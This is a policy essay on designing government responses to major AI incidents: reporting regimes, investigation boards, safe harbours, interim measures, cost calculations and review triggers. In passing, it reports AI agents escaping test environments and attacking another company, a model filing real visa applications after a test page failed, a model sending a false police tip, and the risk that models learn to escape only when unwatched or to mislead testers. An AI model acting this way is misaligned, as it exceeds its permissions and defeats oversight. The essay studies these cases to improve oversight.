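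The AI Security Institute found that the best open model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months earlier. If the current gap holds, governments have about half a year after a closed model shows a dangerous ability before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Few legislatures can pass a law that quickly, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious may act too late.

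Alexander makes a related point about slowing AI development. Next year's models will always be more useful for safety research than this year's, so there is always a reason to wait another year, until it is too late. He does not think that point has come, but he expects international agreement to take so long that governments should start work on it now. An open letter from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies similarly urges the American government to support developing the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, without asking for a slowdown yet. Preparing this way costs much less than slowing down, and it keeps the choice open for longer.

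### Overreacting, underreacting and freezing

People who want a sensible response to AI incidents disagree about which mistake governments are most likely to make.

Some people fear that a shock will lead to a drastic policy that has little to do with it, and their best historical evidence is the invasion of Iraq. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes how a faction of Republicans had called for regime change in Iraq since 1997. Before the September 11 attacks, the faction was one of several groups in the government, and President Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but the attacks seemed to confirm the faction's general view of the world. Vice President Dick Cheney was also terrified of something worse, partly because of war games in which a smallpox attack killed millions. The administration persuaded itself and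 much of the public that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not.

Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who says he is no expert on the war, concludes that an AI disaster might empower a faction mainly worried about a different problem. Misuse of AI by criminals, for example, could strengthen people who fear that AI will take over. They might choose bad policies or carry them out badly. One reader objected that he had left out oil. Oil would be a different motive, but it fits his argument that the invasion's supporters already wanted it before the attacks.

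The analogy has limits. The 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and the July breach killed nobody, so the pressure to act is far weaker. A shock also doesn't always help those who want more control. In a comment on the essay, Dylan Matthews recalled that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model with relatively little computing power, many people argued that this made chip export controls more important, but he thought it had probably helped the opponents of regulation.

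Some evidence suggests that AI policy has already overreached. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Platformer reports that the government had also required companies to limit their models' hacking abilities before release. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, leading American models refused to help, so it used a Chinese one. The precaution against AI hacking had hindered a victim of it, though the harm was small because the model was only used to analyse the attack afterwards.

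Klonick, a law professor, worries most about rules aimed at the wrong cause. She argues that OpenAI described its own security failure as a story about astonishingly capable models, which makes a kill switch look like the obvious remedy. She thinks Congress should instead address weak containment, missing outside oversight and unclear liability. Her criticism of the kill switch is sound, but the bill was written before OpenAI gave its account, so the bill looks more like Shlegeris's case of a shock helping a policy that people already wanted.

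Others think governments will do too little. Toner points out that no existing policy on frontier AI would have forced anyone to disclose the breach. The White House had begun to insist on safety tests before companies released new models, but the main model behind the breach was never meant for release. OpenAI's policy was to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking ability until it had adequate safeguards. In July the company did not answer when Platformer asked whether the breach met that standard. Many online replies to the newsletter's author dismissed the event as marketing.

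History also offers some support for the fear that the response will be too weak. Mueller and Stewart note that after a bomb in the luggage hold destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, the United States did not X-ray all checked bags until after the 2001 attacks. They count this as restraint, but it could also have been neglect. Shlegeris observes that COVID-19 did not make people fear a much worse pandemic in the way that the 2001 attacks made them fear worse attacks. Congress has passed no new federal law so far, so it currently looks more likely to do too little than too much, though a second, deadlier incident could change that within weeks.

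A last group fears that rules written for today's models will stay in force long after those models are gone. Klonick compares such rules to the privacy rules that led to cookie notices on websites, which persist although people know they achieve little. Rapid progress in AI makes this problem worse. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a rule that legislators first review after two years will by then apply to models that can complete tasks more than 30 times as long as when the rule was passed.

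The fear of lock-in applies mainly to rules that contain technical details, such as a computing threshold. A duty to report when an agent leaves its test environment would make as much sense for the models of 2030 as for today's. Lock-in may even help if the risk is rising. The $200 million safeguard would be worth keeping through two years in which it failed a cost-benefit test, because the danger would be growing. The shoe rule outlived its purpose because the danger did not grow.

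### What carries over whatever the size of the risk

Changing the estimated risk mostly leaves the ranking of safeguards the same, as it did for cockpit doors and air marshals. If the risk from AI is ten times higher than sceptics believe, good safeguards become worth much more money and some mediocre ones become worth buying, but the good ones should still come first.

Targeting and testing matter at any level of risk. A remedy for the wrong failure does not become more useful when the danger is greater, and a higher terrorist threat would have made it more important for TSA to test behaviour detection before hiring thousands of officers. Urgent programmes can move faster and still run trials, as Operation Warp Speed did.

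Evaluation is more valuable for AI than it was for terrorism. A study done ten years late still describes a steady hazard fairly well, but if the hazard changes every year, late findings may describe models that nobody uses any more. Officials then also need evidence from the start to know whether the risk is rising.

How much to spend and how long to wait both depend on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the yearly risk of a $10 billion disaster at 0.1 per cent should pay no more than $5 million a year for a safeguard that would halve it, while someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should pay up to $500 million. The homeland security studies cannot show which estimate is right.

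## How should a response to a major AI incident be designed?

Officials who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on most of what to do after an incident. Researchers have proposed several ways of handling AI incidents, and the record since 2001 helps show which parts of these proposals matter most.

### Plans written before the incident

Political attention fades, so a government that starts designing its response after an incident may finish too late. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September, eight weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July breach (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

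Congress can move faster when it has a text to work from. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, which is proposing amendments to the bill's sponsors. The breach became public near the end of those seven weeks.

Several researchers therefore want governments to plan in advance. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, proposes contingency plans for a range of AI scenarios and regular exercises to rehearse them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, makes a similar case for incidents in which people can no longer constrain an autonomous system. Rehearsals matter as much as plans. Britain had plans for emergency buying in 2020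 but had never tried them in a pandemic exercise. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two AI exercises in 2024, the first with companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, and used what it learned to write a guide to sharing information.

A plan also needs legal powers that are still in force. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct industry in an emergency, but Egan and colleagues noted that, as of 1 November 2025, its main authorities had expired and Congress had not renewed them.

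Drafting a response early is risky because a finished plan makes it easier for advocates to attach an old idea to a new problem. The Kill Switch Act, for example, predates the breach and would probably not have addressed it. It would be safer to prepare several modest plans for different causes, such as weak isolation of test agents, theft of a model or misuse by criminals, and to choose between them only when investigators have some idea of what went wrong.

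### The first days

A response should first stop the harm. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a three-phase system modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. In the preparatory phase, a company writes a "national security case" before it releases a model, arguing claim by claim that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. In the rapid response phase, the company must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency can coordinate containment. In the last phase, the agency investigates and can require every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

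The proposal's best idea is to define an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose a company claims that its shopping agent cannot open accounts on other websites. If the agent opens one, the company has to report it, even if nobody loses money. Ortega's scheme covers only models that are already public, so it would have missed the July breach, though he says companies could in principle write the same document for models they use internally.

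Ortega's 24-hour deadline and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline both start when the company finds out about an incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't notice until late September, and the police found out in early October. A strict deadline would have shortened that delay by days, whereas better monitoring could have shortened it by two months.

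Containment can also go too far. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot see what their AI systems are doing may shut down far more than necessary. A company that can tell which agents left a test environment can stop those agents without shutting down a hospital system that uses the same model. British governments closed schools in 2020 without looking closely at how this would affect children. A government should at least find out who depends on a popular model before ordering it offline.

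Shutting a system down can destroy the evidence of what it did. OpenAI encrypted the research model it deactivated after the breach, so investigators might still be able to study it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep. It also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. Such tracing would have spared Hugging Face five days of not knowing who had attacked it. Records are just as useful for judging the response later. TSA never collected the data it needed to tell whether Quiet Skies worked.

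Establishing the cause takes longer, and the first explanation is often wrong, as it was after the crash of TWA flight 800. Companies make similar mistakes about their own systems. After Chinese state hackers broke into American officials' email in 2023, Microsoft published an explanation that misidentified the cause, according to Egan and colleagues. Investigators can publish a provisional cause, say how confident they are in it and name a date for the next update.

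An incident may also have more than one cause. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. One cause was that the test had a broken page and access to the live internet, which is easy to fix. The other was that the model carried on when it should have stopped, and fixing that may require different training.

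### Who investigates

GovAI says that the inquiries into the July breach were voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions. It recommends independent investigations of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also calls for an independent investigation agency, supported by compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and a channel for the public. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, holds about 1,600 cases, and as far as the Canary Institute's commentary could establish, nobody with the power to ask follow-up questions has investigated any of them.

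The United States has tried something similar for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021, examined the Microsoft breach and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. According to Egan and colleagues, its members were part-time, it finished only three investigations, and it had no power to demand evidence, so telecoms companies became reluctant to cooperate when it looked into Chinese intrusions into their networks. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025 before they had finished that investigation. Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members, the power to subpoena evidence and some protection from liability for companies that cooperate.

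*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, has lasted some sixty years because Congress created it by law, whereas a memo was enough to dissolve the cyber board. A law can keep a board open, but it doesn't ensure that the board can do its work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was also created by law, and it still lost its quorum. Congress could let the staff of a board without a quorum publish findings, or give part of the job to GAO, which answers to Congress.

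The same commentary criticizes the FRONTIER Act for requiring incident reports without providing anyone to investigate them. This criticism is fair for most developers, because the bill requires a report to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves the rest to later regulations. It is overstated for the largest developers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Commerce Department could order a new outside assessment after a critical safety incident, and the assessors would have a right to access the company's records, staff and systems. This provision would cover about five companies.

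An investigation body would not cost much. Egan and colleagues estimated that properly staffing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, would cost $59.2 million a year. The air marshals cost more than ten times as much. The estimate covers 100 people at about $342,000 each, including overheads, plus $20 million for contracts, grants and travel and $5 million for computing. The office had been getting about $10 million a year.

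### Reports that end up in court

A good incident report states what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that such a report is as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, and company lawyers know this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes safe harbours, rules that protect companies from liability arising from their reports. GovAI suggests piloting them first. Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) says that New York's new AI safety law already gives some organisations a reason not to report. The paper recommends reducing the burden of filing reports and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

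The best precedent for incident reporting is aviation, where people who promptly volunteer a report of a near miss are almost always immune from discipline, and the industry learns from mistakes that nobody else saw. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a smaller step by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

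Legal protection should cover a company's incident report but not the conduct it describes, because full immunity could reward negligence and leave victims with nothing. Hugging Face could then sue OpenAI over the breach using its own logs and any other evidence, but could not quote OpenAI's report to the government. American law similarly bars people suing for damages over air crashes from using the NTSB's conclusions about the cause. A company that reported late or lied would lose the protection.

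Who receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and distinguishes those run by regulators from those run by agencies with no power to regulate. Companies will probably tell more to an office that cannot punish them. The FRONTIER Act would send confidential reports to the same official who writes the rules.

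Employees also need protection because they often see a problem first, as the OpenAI team that spotted the message board in May did. Anyone, including employees, can use the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel, but officials must review only the reports that developers file. The bill also doesn't stop a company from firing an employee who uses the channel. The June draft contained whistleblower protection, and the Canary Institute's commentary says a short amendment could restore it. Government employees face a risk of retaliation too. The air marshals who exposed Quiet Skies say they faced leak investigations.

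This protection should be permanent. A 2015 law that kept companies' reports of cyber threats out of lawsuits expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later. A company deciding whether to be candid needs to know that the protection will still apply if it is sued years later.

### The first months

Interim measures should address the cause as currently understood, and policymakers should state from the start what would end them. The total ban on liquids in 2006 is the model, because laboratory tests let TSA relax it within weeks. By contrast, TSA never said what evidence would end its rule that passengers remove their shoes.

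In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations as an interim measure. The suspension targeted the right weakness, and the company itself bore the burden. A government could require the same of every large developer until each had shown that an outside team had tried and failed to get agents out of its test environments.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order is the best template in current legislation. An order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix the developer could make. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary must withdraw the order once those conditions are met, and that Congress receives a copy of every order and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power. The bill reserves these orders for imminent catastrophes, but the same terms would suit a modest rule about test environments.

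### Before any lasting rule

Officials drafting a permanent rule can start by checking how it would have handled the incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten real cases to see whether, when and on what evidence each would have triggered an alarm. Five cases would have been escalated, two would have produced a lower-level alert and three would have been discarded.

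One of the three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had listed as a near miss. The criteria were designed to catch near misses but failed to catch this one, which is a good reason to test every draft this way, though outsiders should choose some of the cases.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate a few kinds of event immediately, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model, whereas the European and Californian laws mostly wait for confirmed harm. Countries must similarly notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would also count related incidents together, because seven agents that each escape from a test for the same reason may look trivial one at a time.

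A draft should also not trigger a response when AI is not involved. Testing it on the technology failures of November 2026 would show whether officials using it would have blamed AI for a network fault.

The next step is to list possible side effects, which nobody did before baggage screening led more people to drive instead of flying. For AI rules, these might include users moving to less safe models, safeguards that hinder defenders, and rushed patches that cause outages. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises a subtler one. If every escape must be reported to the federal government, developers have a strong reason to train models until the escapes stop. That training may teach models not to try, or to try only when nobody is watching, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

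### Two invented measures

The last check before adopting a lasting rule is a break-even calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government is choosing between two measures. Measure A is an investigation body that costs $50 million a year and reduces the risk by 5 per cent, because companies fix the faults it finds. Measure B is a broad restriction on the most capable models that costs $20 billion a year, mostly in lost services, and reduces the risk by 50 per cent.

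For an incident that costs $10 billion, the sums are:

Measure A: $50 million ÷ ($10 billion × 5%) = 0.1 incidents a year

Measure B: $20 billion ÷ ($10 billion × 50%) = 4 incidents a year

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Risk removed | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Break-even if an incident costs $10 billion | one every 10 years | 4 a year |
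| Break-even if an incident costs $1 trillion | 0.1 per cent chance a year | 4 per cent chance a year |

Incidents must be 40 times as frequent to justify buying B as to justify buying A, whatever the size of the loss. Two people who put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.2 per cent and 3 per cent should both buy A and reject B, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 15.

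A has the better ratio but may not be enough on its own. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, B saves $50 billion at a cost of $20 billion, a net gain of $30 billion, while A's net gain is just under $5 billion. Stopping at A because of its better ratio would then be an expensive mistake. With A already in place, B is worth adding once the yearly chance passes about 4.2 per cent.

The least certain estimate is that A removes 5 per cent of the risk, because investigators prevent nothing unless companies act on their findings, and nobody has measured how often they would. But A would give as much protection per dollar as B even if it removed only an eighth of 1 per cent of the risk. The estimate that B removes 50 per cent is also doubtful, because the restriction could push some users towards unregulated models. If B removed only 40 per cent as a result, its break-even chance would rise from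 4 to 5 per cent.

A can also help to settle whether B is necessary. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. B is then worth buying on average, but if the true figure is 1 per cent it wastes $15 billion a year. Since there is an even chance of that, knowing the true figure would be worth $7.5 billion a year on average, 150 times what A costs. Investigations would not fully settle the question, but they would pay for themselves even if they supplied only a small part of the answer.

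### Testing, money and published results

Once a rule is in force, someone other than its author needs to evaluate whether it works. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. Organisations restricted products, paid compensation or denied that there was a problem. The researchers left the question of whether these responses worked to later studies. In 2006, Lum and colleagues found a similar lack of evaluation in counterterrorism.

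Outside testers could try to get AI agents out of a developer's test environment, as undercover officers try to get dummy weapons past a checkpoint. The results would need careful reading, because Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to prevent this. Testers can at least hide from the developer's staff which escapes are planted, a precaution that the study of TSA's behaviour detection officers lacked.

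Someone also needs to follow up on the problems found, as the unresolved findings of TSA's covert testers showed. GovAI therefore wants developers to produce a plan for fixing each failure, officials to check that they carry it out, and the whole industry to hear the lessons.

Few programmes after 2001 had money set aside for evaluation. The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money, according to the Canary Institute's commentary, although it lets officials charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Setting aside one per cent of a programme's budget for evaluation would be a reasonable start. For Measure B that is $200 million a year, which would pay for itself if evaluation had a 1 in 100 chance each year of showing that B is useless and ending it a year sooner.

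Agencies should publish their measures of success before the results come in. FEMA set goals for its urban security grants only after nine years of spending. For control incidents, useful measures would include how long after an agent's first uninstructed action the company notices, and the share of staged escape attempts that its monitors catch. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure on its own because it rises when companies look harder.

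### Review dates, and triggers in both directions

Current AI bills contain some review clauses but little that would force a decision on whether to keep the whole law. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act had one clear expiry date, a three-year limit on its override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors' summary of the July bill mentions no expiry date for the act or for its narrower block on state rules. Officials would have to review the rules for companies' safety frameworks every year. Every two years, they would also have to review the thresholds that determine which companies the act covers, though they could only raise them. The Kill Switch Act requires yearly updates to its definitions and has no expiry date either.

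Expiry dates have a mixed record, and for AI they risk discouraging investment. Few firms would train staff to assess AI developers if the market for assessments might vanish in two years. Chemical companies that had paid to meet federal security standards were among those who wanted the standards renewed. The parts of a regime that take investment to build, such as reporting systems, investigators and outside assessors, should therefore have a fixed review date but continue unless Congress ends them. Broad restrictions like Measure B, and powers to search or suspend, should lapse unless Congress renews them.

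The other risk is that companies wait out a temporary rule. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the rule lasts two, a company may delay in the hope that the rule lapses first. Penalties that build up daily make this expensive. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million a day for each violation, or up to $365 million for a year's delay on a single violation, which would matter to most companies but perhaps not to the largest. The law should also let the government pursue violations after the rule has lapsed, much as the expired Patriot Act powers still applied to investigations already under way.

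Legislators can agree in advance on triggers that let a rule respond to evidence between review dates. Zhang and colleagues describe frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to safeguards if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. A Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release. These triggers only tighten requirements. Ortega's regime is also designed to become stricter as models become more dangerous, and neither scheme includes criteria for loosening the requirements.

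For harms that build up gradually, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses rise above a set level. If companies normally report ten control incidents a quarter, chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one quarter in 300. But a jump in reports may only mean that companies looked harder, so it should start an investigation rather than automatically tighten the rules.

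Requirements imposed after an incident should be loosened on the basis of test results, not just because no further incident has occurred. If outside testers make 300 attempts to get AI agents out of a developer's environment and all fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that the methods they tried succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. That could be enough to drop a costly interim requirement until a more capable model arrives and the tests have to be repeated.
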